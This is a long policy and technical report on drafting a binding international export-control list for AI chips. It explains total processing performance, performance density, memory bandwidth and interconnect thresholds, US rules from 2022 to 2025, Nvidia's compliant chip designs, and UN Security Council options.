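# Specifying AI chips and compute thresholds for a binding international control list

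## What a binding list of AI chips would have to do

A control list is a legal list of goods, software and technology that nobody may export without a licence, or in some cases at all. Governments have kept such lists for decades to restrict trade in nuclear equipment, weapons chemicals and fast computers. An entry describes goods by technical properties, such as pressure, purity or speed, so that it covers every manufacturer's version and still applies if a product is renamed. The United States has controlled the chips that train and run advanced AI systems in this way since October 2022.

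American rules bind only those whom American law can reach. A list that also bound other states would need a treaty or a UN Security Council decision. Its drafters would have to know the list's purpose before they could decide which chip properties to include in the entry and what values to set for them.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, most of them arranged in tables called matrices. Training and running the model both consist mostly of multiplying matrices. To fill one cell of the result, the computer multiplies a row of one matrix by a column of another, number by number, and adds up the products. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions (2 × 4,096³). Each cell can be calculated independently, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can fill many cells at once. Many AI chips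 descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers built to draw images on a screen because that job requires the same repetitive arithmetic.

Rules on AI hardware rely on computing rate more than on any other property. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to halt large training runs worldwide, distinguishes two easily confused units. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a whole training run, and FLOP/s is the speed at which a chip or cluster of chips can do them. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days, or longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed.

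A figure for operations per second means little without the bit length, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A typical AI chip does roughly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, but less precisely. AI training works well with short numbers, while much scientific simulation needs 64 bits, so bit length also helps distinguish AI chips from those a weather service would buy.

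The other two properties measure how fast a chip moves data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it moves data to and from its memory. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations a second but fetch only 3 trillion bytes in that time has to perform more than 330 operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because the thousands of chips in a large training run have to combine their partial results repeatedly.

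Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep memory and interconnect for secondary checks because they consider both too complex and variable to give a clear trigger. That makes sense for their purpose of deciding when a training run must stop. The argument is weaker for an export list, where a manufacturer classifies each product once and has time to look up several figures.

### How exporters and customs officers use an entry

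An engineer or compliance officer at the exporting company compares the figures on the chip's data sheet with the entry to decide whether the chip falls under it, a step called classification. If it does, the company applies to its government for a licence and names the buyer, the destination and the intended use. Each entry in the American system has a code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives 3A090 and 4A090 as the codes for advanced AI chips. The 3 stands for electronics and the 4 for computers, so a bare chip and a server built around it come under separate entries.

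A customs officer has much less information to work with. The declaration shows a tariff code, but tariff codes exist to set duties, and one international code covers processors of every kind, including the controller in a washing machine. Nobody can measure a chip's computing rate at a border post. The officer can read a part number, check it against a list of known controlled models, and hold the shipment while the licensing office reviews it. An entry is therefore nearly useless at the border if its figures, however exact, do not translate into part numbers.

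Even a perfect list entry is not enough to make export controls work. Ansari points out that the controls rely on somebody being able to verify the end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a barred customer from renting the same computing through the cloud or assembling it from weaker chips. The controls themselves do not provide these abilities.

### What makes a list binding

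Whether anyone has to obey a list depends on the legal instrument behind it. A national rule binds the people and companies under that state's law, and the government can change it quickly. The United States also applies its rules to some chips that foreign firms make with American technology. But other governments have no obligation to follow a national rule.

Supplier groups are exporting states that agree on a common list of goods to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. Members decide by consensus, and their commitments are political rather than legal. The list has legal force in a member state only once that state adopts it into domestic law, and states outside the group have made no commitment to follow it.

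A treaty creates a legal duty only for the states that join it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, has annexed schedules of chemicals that every party must control. A state that doesn't join remains free to make and sell those chemicals.

Only the Security Council can bind nearly every state without each one's consent. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of force, such as interrupting trade, and Article 25 commits all UN members to carry out its decisions. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The Council used these powers to impose sanctions on North Korea, which include lists of banned nuclear and missile goods.

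The Article 39 determination would be mostly a political step, even for a commercial product such as a chip. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes such determinations as political rather than strictly legal. It notes that the Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace in 2014. But nobody has worked out how the test would apply to AI. *Aware but Unwired* (Center on International Cooperation, New York University, September 2026) counts this among five gaps in the Council's readiness.

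The Council has also imposed rules on all states, not just measures against single countries. Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every state to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It has no list of its own and defines the goods by reference to existing treaties, supplier arrangements and national lists. Some states object on principle to the Council making general rules of this kind. According to Security Council Report, Egypt said in a 2024 debate on cyber threats that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". A general rule on AI chips would meet the same complaint, and the Council would have to write its own list because there is no agreed international list of such chips to refer to.

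In every case, national law imposes the duty on the exporter. A Council list would therefore have to mean the same thing in the statutes of 193 member states, many of which have no chip engineers in their licensing offices.

### What the list is for decides the numbers

If a list is meant to deny chips to one named state or armed group, its threshold can be low, because it would restrict trade with only one destination. A high threshold would be easy to defeat, since four chips at a quarter of the speed have the same combined rate on paper as one fast chip. How close they come in practice depends on the interconnect, so there is reason to include that in the list's criteria as well. A low threshold would disrupt more trade if the target were a large economy that buys ordinary electronics in bulk.

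If every transfer needed a licence, whatever the destination, officials would approve most applications. The benefit would come from knowing where the chips went and stopping the few bad sales. Officials would also have to review applications for harmless products above the threshold, which argues for setting it high, near the level of the chips that data centres buy in bulk. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a registration threshold for data-centre chips could be comparatively low, because a registry costs little to run and would make it much easier to extend oversight later if those chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected. A list could have both, with a lower threshold for registration and a higher one for licensing.

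The most ambitious purpose is to cap what anyone may hold outside monitored sites. Aarne and Petrie start from a proposed security processor, mounted with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, that would let the owner prove what the chip has been doing. Chips without it would be registered, and inspectors would visit at random to check that the registered owner still had them and had not built them into a powerful undeclared cluster. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a legal precedent for such a cap. It lets each party hold no more than one tonne in total of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and only for permitted purposes such as medical research.

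A cap needs one number to define which chips count and another to set the permitted quantity, and a careless definition can make the quantity limit ineffective. For example, a cap might allow 1,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia) and exclude chips below a tenth of an H100. A holder at the cap could then buy 10,000 chips just under that threshold and nearly double the permitted capacity without breaking any rule. The definition therefore has to cover chips well down the product range.

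A cap must also cover chips that a state makes and keeps at home, which an export list does not cover. Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from producing uncontrolled chips above the agreed level, so the thresholds would hold only as long as the producing states kept agreeing to them.

### Five tests for a parameter

The danger lies in what AI models can do, but Ansari gives the usual reasons for controlling hardware instead: computing is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, sellers can withhold chips, and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold or count. Five tests help to decide which properties of a chip belong on the list.

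The parameter should track the danger. Computing rate does so only indirectly, as Al Ramiah and colleagues accept, but they prefer it to direct tests of dangerous capabilities because those tests miss failures that nobody has thought of. A chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, for example, would not meet this requirement because it has little to do with training or running large models.

A binding list should define controlled chips by a figure that an exporter can read from a data sheet or a laboratory can measure. Licensing offices in different countries have to reach the same answer about the same chip, and under a binding list a disagreement between them becomes a dispute about whether a state has broken international law.

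The list should be hard for manufacturers to design around. If an entry names only one property, a company can reduce that property to just below the limit and leave the rest of the chip unchanged. Careful drafting can reduce this problem considerably. Aarne and Petrie judge that the October 2023 revision of the US controls covered the relevant chips well enough that widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. The smuggling is a failure of enforcement, but it is also fairly good evidence that the definition worked.

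A threshold on computing rate does worst at sparing ordinary goods. Aarne and Petrie observe that Nvidia's leading gaming GPUs are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data-centre GPUs, and are arguably better value, so no threshold on speed alone will separate the two. Aarne and Petrie would still exempt consumer chips, provided that governments limit the chips' usefulness in large clusters and watch for stockpiling. They argue that too few of these chips exist to build a large stockpile, and that a buyer who tried would be conspicuous. This argument is persuasive for a worldwide cap, but less so for denying chips to a small state or an armed group, which might do harm with a few hundred cards.

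Finally, the threshold should last. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold obsolete soon, because developers will need less computing for the same capability. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help those with the most computing, who will stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences, so governing the moving frontier is enough. If the concern is the most capable systems in the world, the threshold can rise with them. But if the concern is a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and each reduction will cover more ordinary hardware.

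### The position in late 2026

No binding international list of AI chips appears to exist. Only debate and proposals had become public by late November 2026, though negotiators could be working on a list in private. Ansari wrote in April that international schemes for governing computing were at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

Security Council Report counts 23 UN Security Council meetings devoted to technology since late 2016, nearly two-thirds of them informal, and only one agreed text on technology as a subject in itself. That text, an October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments, imposes no obligations. At an open debate on AI in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for coherent global regulatory frameworks, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the Council's fifteen members issued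 a joint statement on AI in December 2025. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the statement takes no direct position on how to govern the technology.

When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Council on 23 September 2026, the requests concerned AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). France called for an international framework, but the United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told members to share good practice and not to set up "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow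 more powerful*. Two months later, Guterres was still asking the Council for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

The United States has a veto, so the Council cannot adopt a list that licenses or caps chips for all states while Washington maintains its objection. A denial list against one country is not obviously a global regulatory scheme, so the American objection may not extend to it. Someone would still have to administer the list, and the Center on International Cooperation finds that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a dedicated subsidiary body on AI. Adding a chip entry to an existing sanctions regime would avoid this obstacle because the regime already has a committee.

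## Measuring processing performance and chip density

A binding list needs a measure of computing rate that every licensing office would calculate in the same way. The first American attempt, the rule of October 2022, multiplied a chip's operations per second by their bit length, but even exporters following this one country's rule calculated the result in several ways. After they complained, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, agreed that its notes were too inadequate to be read consistently. Its revision of October 2023 replaced the measure with a defined quantity, total processing performance (TPP), and added notes that settle most of the ambiguities.

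### How to calculate TPP

Engineers call the basic step of matrix multiplication a multiply-accumulate and write it as D = A × B + C, where C is the running total. Nvidia's data-centre chips have dedicated circuits for it, called Tensor Cores. The first version, from 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices in one clock cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The result has 16 cells and each cell needs four products, which makes 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle.

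Suppose a chip has 640 of these blocks and a clock that ticks 1.5 billion times a second. At most, it could do 640 × 64 × 1.5 billion multiply-accumulates a second, or about 61 trillion. The American rule's name for this maximum, in trillions, is MacTOPS, and the formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The factor of two is a convention that counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers follow it, so this chip's data sheet would give about 123 trillion operations a second. An exporter who starts from the data sheet must not double the figure again. At 16 bits the chip scores 123 × 16, or about 1,970.

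The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. Chips often multiply short numbers but keep the running total in a longer format to preserve accuracy. A chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products into a 32-bit total therefore counts as a 16-bit chip. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. Without this note, two offices could calculate scores for the same chip that differ by a factor of two.

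Data sheets can also mislead by listing a chip's speed on sparse matrices, which contain many zeros. Some chips process these faster because they can skip the multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version of this feature requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring numbers, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, and it doubles the advertised rate. Exporters have to use the figure for dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing. For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits with sparsity and 989 trillion without it.

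Nvidia's dense rates for the version of the H100 that goes into large servers give these scores:

| Bit length | Trillion operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16 | 989 | 15,824 |
| 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The H100's score is almost the same at 16 and 8 bits, because at 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The two scores differ by 8 points because of rounding on the data sheet. Without weighting by bit length, the chip would score either 989 or 1,979, depending on which line of the data sheet the exporter read. The H100 scores much lower at 64 bits because Nvidia devoted less of the circuitry to that format. The highest score counts, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting a format that the chip handles badly.

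The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters to add up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the total covers the whole circuit board, because American rules define an integrated circuit very broadly. Two chips that score 3,000 each count as one item with a score of 6,000 if the manufacturer mounts them on the same board. A binding list would have to include that definition, because a state whose law treats each packaged chip as a separate item would otherwise allow the same board to be exported.

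The score can also change during production. Manufacturers often switch off part of a chip during testing and packaging, so a bare piece of silicon may score higher than the finished product. If a package holds several pieces, each piece scores lower than the whole package. CSET mentions both cases, which matter to an international list because silicon often crosses borders between the factory that makes it and the plant that packages it.

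That factory, known as a foundry, may not be able to work out the score. Foundries make chips from customers' design files and, according to CSET, have no technology to check those files against the TPP and density limits. They rely mostly on what the customer tells them. The bureau therefore gave them a cruder warning sign. If a product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry must investigate before shipping it to a restricted destination or customer. This would be a poor legal definition of an AI chip, but it is a useful check for companies that cannot apply the actual definition.

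### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 entry covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. To score 4,800, a chip must do 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, does 312 trillion at 16 bits and scores 4,992, just above the threshold.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe their silicon as basically identical to that of the A100 and H100, except that the new chips had slower links to other chips and the H800 had weaker 64-bit arithmetic. The H800 was legal to export even though its processing performance was more than three times the threshold. The loophole existed because the rule covered only chips that met both the processing and link-speed thresholds, so it is weak evidence against the processing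 measure itself.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect condition, which brought every data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more under the entry. Buyers could still avoid the threshold by buying several weaker chips. Four chips that score 4,000 each fall outside the entry but together roughly match one H100 on paper.

Lowering the threshold was the obvious remedy. CSET thinks that officials probably wanted to go down to 1,600 but could not do so on TPP alone, because they would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. They needed a way to tell a small modern chip from a large old one, and they used performance density:

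Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Newer manufacturing processes and designs fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre, which usually makes the chip more energy-efficient and cheaper to train models on. Nvidia lists the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

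Dividing a chip into smaller ones does not change its performance density. A quarter of an H100 would have a processing performance of 3,956 on about 204 square millimetres, so its density would still be 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it added the measure to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by purchasing more of the smaller data-centre chips.

The 2023 entry has two tiers, and a chip falls into a tier if it meets either of the tier's two tests.

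| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Data-centre chips in the upper tier need a full licence for the restricted destinations, and the bureau refuses most applications for China. An exporter of lower-tier data-centre chips could notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping to China and proceed if the bureau did not object. The entry excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, unless they score 4,800 or more.

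A chip with a performance density of exactly 5.92 would need a die of about 811 square millimetres to score 4,800, which is almost the size of the H100's die and close to the largest that current machines can print. In effect, the upper tier covers any chip that scores at least 1,600 and is at least as dense as a full-sized chip at the old threshold of 4,800.

The entry does not cover chips that score below 1,600, whatever their density. A chip with a tenth of an H100's processing performance would score 1,582, so it would not be covered. To match one H100 on paper, a buyer would have to link ten of these chips on ten separate boards. That is a serious handicap for a large training run, but less of one for a group that wants to run many copies of a small model, since each copy can stay on its own chip.

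The January 2025 version, which Del Sozzo and colleagues set out, kept the tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry again the following month, so anyone adopting the American wording should start from the current text.

### What a larger die does to the score

A manufacturer can lower a chip's density by spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive to produce but no slower. A chip that scores 3,000 on a die of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, which puts it in the upper tier. At 800 square millimetres, its density is 3.75 and it drops to the lower tier. Above 1,875 square millimetres, the entry no longer covers it.

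The area that a data-centre chip needs to escape both tiers depends on its score:

| TPP | Density must be below | Area must be above |
|---|---|---|
| under 1,600 | no limit | no limit |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 500 mm² |
| 2,399 | 3.2 | 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | 1.6 | 1,500 mm² |
| 4,799 | 1.6 | 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | no escape | no escape |

Since a single die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, the table leaves designers one attractive option, which is a chip that scores just under 2,400 on a die of more than 750 square millimetres. Nvidia's H20 fits this description almost exactly. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, the highest-scoring Nvidia chip available in the United States in their data, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Because the H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic performance, these ratios put the B300 at about 56,000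 and the H20 at about 2,370. The H20 belongs to the same family as the H100, and on a die of the same size its density would be 2.9.

Adding silicon to a chip to get under the density limits is possible but expensive, and the definition of die area makes it harder. The definition counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon and which manufacturers generally use in processes of 16 nanometres and below. A manufacturer therefore can't increase the area with cheap silicon made in an older process. Separate memory stacks don't count either, according to an official briefing in November 2023 that CSET reports. Caches, the small stores of fast memory built into the logic die, do count, so a designer could enlarge them to lower the density, and at least some of the extra silicon would be useful.

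The definition also does not say how to treat a chip with no non-planar transistors. Such a chip has an applicable die area of zero, so its performance density cannot be calculated. It is unlikely to be powerful, and the 4,800 test would still apply to it, but a text that has to work in 193 legal systems should cover the case explicitly.

Density is harder to check than TPP because manufacturers advertise speed but often leave die area off the data sheet. When CSET classified more than 100 chips, it could not calculate density for some of them because it could not find their die area. A laboratory can open a package and measure the silicon, but few licensing offices have a laboratory, and a reseller may not know the area either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) partly addressed this problem by requiring exporters who use the notification route to state the TPP and density and attach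 a data sheet or similar document. A binding list could go further and require manufacturers to declare the die area of every data-centre chip they sell, so that officials in importing and transit states could look it up.

### Objections to the measure

TPP is a theoretical maximum that chips seldom reach, and how far they fall short depends on the work. When a model writes text for a single user, the chip has to fetch nearly every number in the model from memory for each word or part of a word, and it uses each number for only one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits, that is two operations for every two bytes, so a chip that fetches 3 trillion bytes a second does only 3 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of the H100's peak. Operators can get much closer to the peak by serving many users at once, because the chip then uses each number it fetches for all of them. Training also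 comes closer to the peak because it reuses numbers heavily.

Two chips with the same TPP can therefore perform very differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize the American processing thresholds on this point, because the thresholds do not include the size or bandwidth of off-chip memory. The gap between peak performance and what users achieve may also widen, since arithmetic rates have been growing faster than memory bandwidth.

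The dispute over precision is about TPP's weighting, which counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If a model works nearly as well at 4 bits, its owner can do four times as many useful operations with the same score. A chip that does 250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and no more at shorter lengths, scores 4,000. A chip that does 900 trillion at 4 bits scores only 3,600, although it would run that model up to 3.6 times as fast.

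This concern already applies to Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia's published rates for the B300 are about three times as high at 4 bits as at 8, so the 4-bit rate sets its TPP. Its TPP of 56,000 corresponds to about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The B300 does about seven times as many operations a second at 4 bits as the H100 does at 8. Its TPP is 3.5 times the H100's, and at 16 bits it is less than three times as fast. All three ratios are correct, and the right one to use depends on whether the buyer's work tolerates short numbers.

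Del Sozzo and colleagues give a reason not to count every operation equally. Nvidia's account of its progress, known as Huang's law after the company's chief executive, compares 16-bit operations on older chips with 4-bit operations on newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the shorter formats can do less, and find that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. Their objection supports some discount for operations on shorter numbers, but does not show that the discount should be exactly proportional to length.

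Drafters who worry about 4-bit chips could keep the formula but count any bit length below 8 as 8. The 4-bit chip in the example would then score 7,200 and fall into the upper tier, while the H100's score would stay the same. Small processors for cameras and phones, which often use short numbers, would also score higher, but most are so far below 1,600 that they would stay under it even if their scores doubled.

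The weighting has the opposite fault at long bit lengths. A chip that did 75 trillion operations a second at 64 bits would score 4,800 even if it were poor at everything else, and it would suit weather forecasting far better than AI. Such a chip is plausible, since Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD's best data-centre chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits. That AMD chip is also fast at short lengths, so the entry would cover it anyway. But a list aimed only at AI could avoid the problem by excluding 64-bit results from the comparison.

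Software affects how much performance a buyer gets from a chip with a given score. AMD's best chip of 2025 was rated 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16 bits, but Del Sozzo and colleagues do not expect it to threaten Nvidia's position. They attribute much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, its programming platform, which is more efficient and more widely supported than rival platforms. Software can also make up for weak hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the calculation to work around their slower links. No chip parameter can account for these gains, because better software may arrive years after the chip is exported.

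### The case for keeping TPP

Calculating TPP requires only a data sheet and some multiplication. Manufacturers have a commercial reason not to understate the figures, since customers use them to compare chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's notes, the highest rate that the manufacturer claims counts. Measuring how fast a chip runs a standard program would take account of memory and software, but it would make a poor legal definition. Each state would need the chip, a test laboratory and the same version of the software. The manufacturer would also know the test in advance, and could ship the chip with a slow driver (the software through which a computer controls the chip) and send the buyer a faster one later.

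A control list also needs less precision than a buyer does, because it only has to put chips on the correct side of a threshold. An H100 is so far above 4,800 that its score could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the result. Errors matter most for chips close to a threshold. Aarne and Petrie similarly hold that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible.

The best practical evidence comes from what happened after October 2023, when Nvidia kept redesigning its chips to stay within the rules. The H20, L20 and L2 were the fastest chips Nvidia could still export under the tiers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues say it designed them mainly for that purpose. But compliance now required a much larger cut in processing performance. The H800 had kept all of the H100's TPP, whereas the H20 kept about 15% of it. A stricter definition may also encourage smuggling, because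 buyers have little reason to take legal risks for an H100 when they can freely buy an H800.

A determined buyer can still make up part of the difference by buying more chips. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it has only 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. Matching one B300's TPP on paper would take about 24 H20s, which would cost roughly five times as much, plus the extra power and networking. A TPP threshold therefore makes computing more expensive for the targeted buyer but does not cap the total amount they can acquire.

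The evidence favours using total processing performance (TPP) as the main test for a binding list and including the American notes on dense matrices, input length and circuit boards in the legal text. Performance density is worth adding if the list is to cover chips with a TPP below 4,800, provided that manufacturers have to declare the die area. Neither metric measures how quickly a chip moves data, which left Nvidia free to compete on that speed with the H20.

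## Measuring memory bandwidth and interconnect

A chip's arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have already arrived from memory or from another chip. How much this slows the chip depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

A chip's break-even value is its peak rate of operations divided by its memory bandwidth. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its break-even value is about 295 operations per byte. If a task needs fewer operations per byte than that, the arithmetic units are idle some of the time, and faster memory would speed up the work. If it needs more, only faster arithmetic helps.

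### Training and text generation

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the kind of work that dominates training, takes about 137 billion operations. At 16 bits, the chip moves about 101 million bytes to read the two matrices and write a third. The intensity is about 1,365 operations per byte, far above the H100's break-even value. The H100 needs at least 139 microseconds for the arithmetic and 30 for moving the data. It does both at once, so the arithmetic determines how long the multiplication takes. Some training steps, such as updating the model's parameters, have a low intensity, but they take less of the time.

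A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip therefore multiplies each matrix by one column of numbers instead of by another matrix. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits takes up 60 billion bytes. To produce one token, the chip reads all of them and does about 60 billion operations, an intensity of one. The H100 needs about 18 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it can write at most 56 tokens a second. Doubling its memory bandwidth would nearly double that rate, while doubling its TPP would make almost no difference.

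Serving many users at once raises the intensity, and in theory the H100 reaches its break-even value at about 295 users. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, and it can't share that work between users. These records are growing, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) grow 30-fold a year. Long conversations can therefore keep text generation dependent on memory even in a busy data centre.

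Reading a user's prompt is more like training, because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. An operator with two kinds of chip can use the one with faster arithmetic to read prompts and the one with faster memory to write answers.

### The 600 GB/s limit

The October 2022 rule had no limit on memory bandwidth. Its 600 GB/s condition counted transfers in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs except its connections to memory. That figure exactly matched the speed of the links between chips on Nvidia's A100, which was already on the market.

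Nvidia got below the interconnect threshold by using fewer links. The A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each, or 600 GB/s in total, and the H100 has eighteen, or 900 GB/s. The A800 and H800, the versions for China, had eight each, or 400 GB/s. The chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server also counted toward the threshold, which brought the H800's total to about 528 GB/s.

The effect on training depended on what share of their time the chips spent exchanging results. If a training step takes ten seconds of arithmetic and one second of exchange on H100s, the exchange takes 2.25 seconds at the H800's link speed, and the whole step takes about 11% longer. If the exchange took as long as the arithmetic on H100s, the step would take about 63% longer on H800s. Programmers have a lot of control over this share, because they can divide the model differently between chips or run the exchange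 during the arithmetic. The cut also affected only the links inside a server. Data moving between servers travels through network cards, which were no slower.

CSET reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect condition in 2023 because it believed chips below the interconnect threshold could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

If an entry covers only chips that have two properties together, manufacturers can avoid it by changing either one. In 2022 it was easier to slow the links, because buyers lost little by it. If the rule had covered chips that met either condition, the H800 would have been controlled whatever its link speed.

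The second condition was meant to keep gaming cards out of the entry, because they have fast arithmetic but no fast links. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,285 TPP, yet anyone could export it to China without a licence under the 2022 rule. CSET uses it as an example of a product that needs an expedited licence for China under the 2023 rule.

Link speed still matters indirectly, although the entry no longer gives a figure for it. According to CSET, officials look for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket when deciding whether a manufacturer designed a chip for data centres.

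### The control on high-bandwidth memory

Most data-centre AI chips get their memory bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and have a very wide connection to it. Del Sozzo and colleagues date its use in Nvidia's data-centre chips to 2016. Desktop cards still use GDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory.

A state that designs its own AI processors may still have to import the memory. The 2023 entry covered finished chips but not HBM sold separately, so a Chinese manufacturer could buy HBM abroad and attach it to a domestic processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* closed this route in December 2024 by adding HBM to the controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's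 note, describes the addition as a way to prevent such loopholes.

The new entry, 3A090.c, uses a measure similar to performance density:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

The control covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. Even the HBM stacks of 2016 come to about 2.8. A GDDR6 memory chip delivers around 64 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, or about 0.4. The threshold falls in the wide gap between these two kinds of memory, so small measurement errors will not change a classification. Selling the memory in smaller pieces would not evade the control, because the area shrinks along with the bandwidth.

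The entry excludes HBM that the manufacturer has packaged with a processor, provided that the package's main function is processing. Officials then classify the whole package as a processor. Someone could exploit this by packaging HBM with a cheap processor, exporting the package and removing the memory afterwards. The "main function" test is meant to prevent this, but it requires judgement, so offices in different countries could easily disagree about it. A memory limit in the processor entry would be firmer, because the package would then be controlled however weak its processor was.

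### The H20

The 2023 rule did not limit the memory in a finished chip, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 even though the H20's TPP is much lower. The table compares the two with the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, and with AMD's MI325X. The TPP and memory bandwidth figures come from the manufacturers' data sheets, and the last column uses the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter model serving one user.

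| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Break-even, operations per byte at 16 bits | Most tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 37 | 67 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 295 | 56 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 206 | 80 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | 218 | 100 |

The H20 generates text about 19% faster than an H100 for one user, but it takes 6.7 times as long to multiply the two large matrices. It also falls behind with many users, because it reaches its break-even value at about 37 users. At 300 users, ignoring the records of their conversations, the H100 could generate up to 16,500 tokens a second and the H20 about 2,500.

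The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has more than twice the H20's TPP score. But it has only a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth and no fast links to other chips, so anyone building a data centre to run large models would want the H20.

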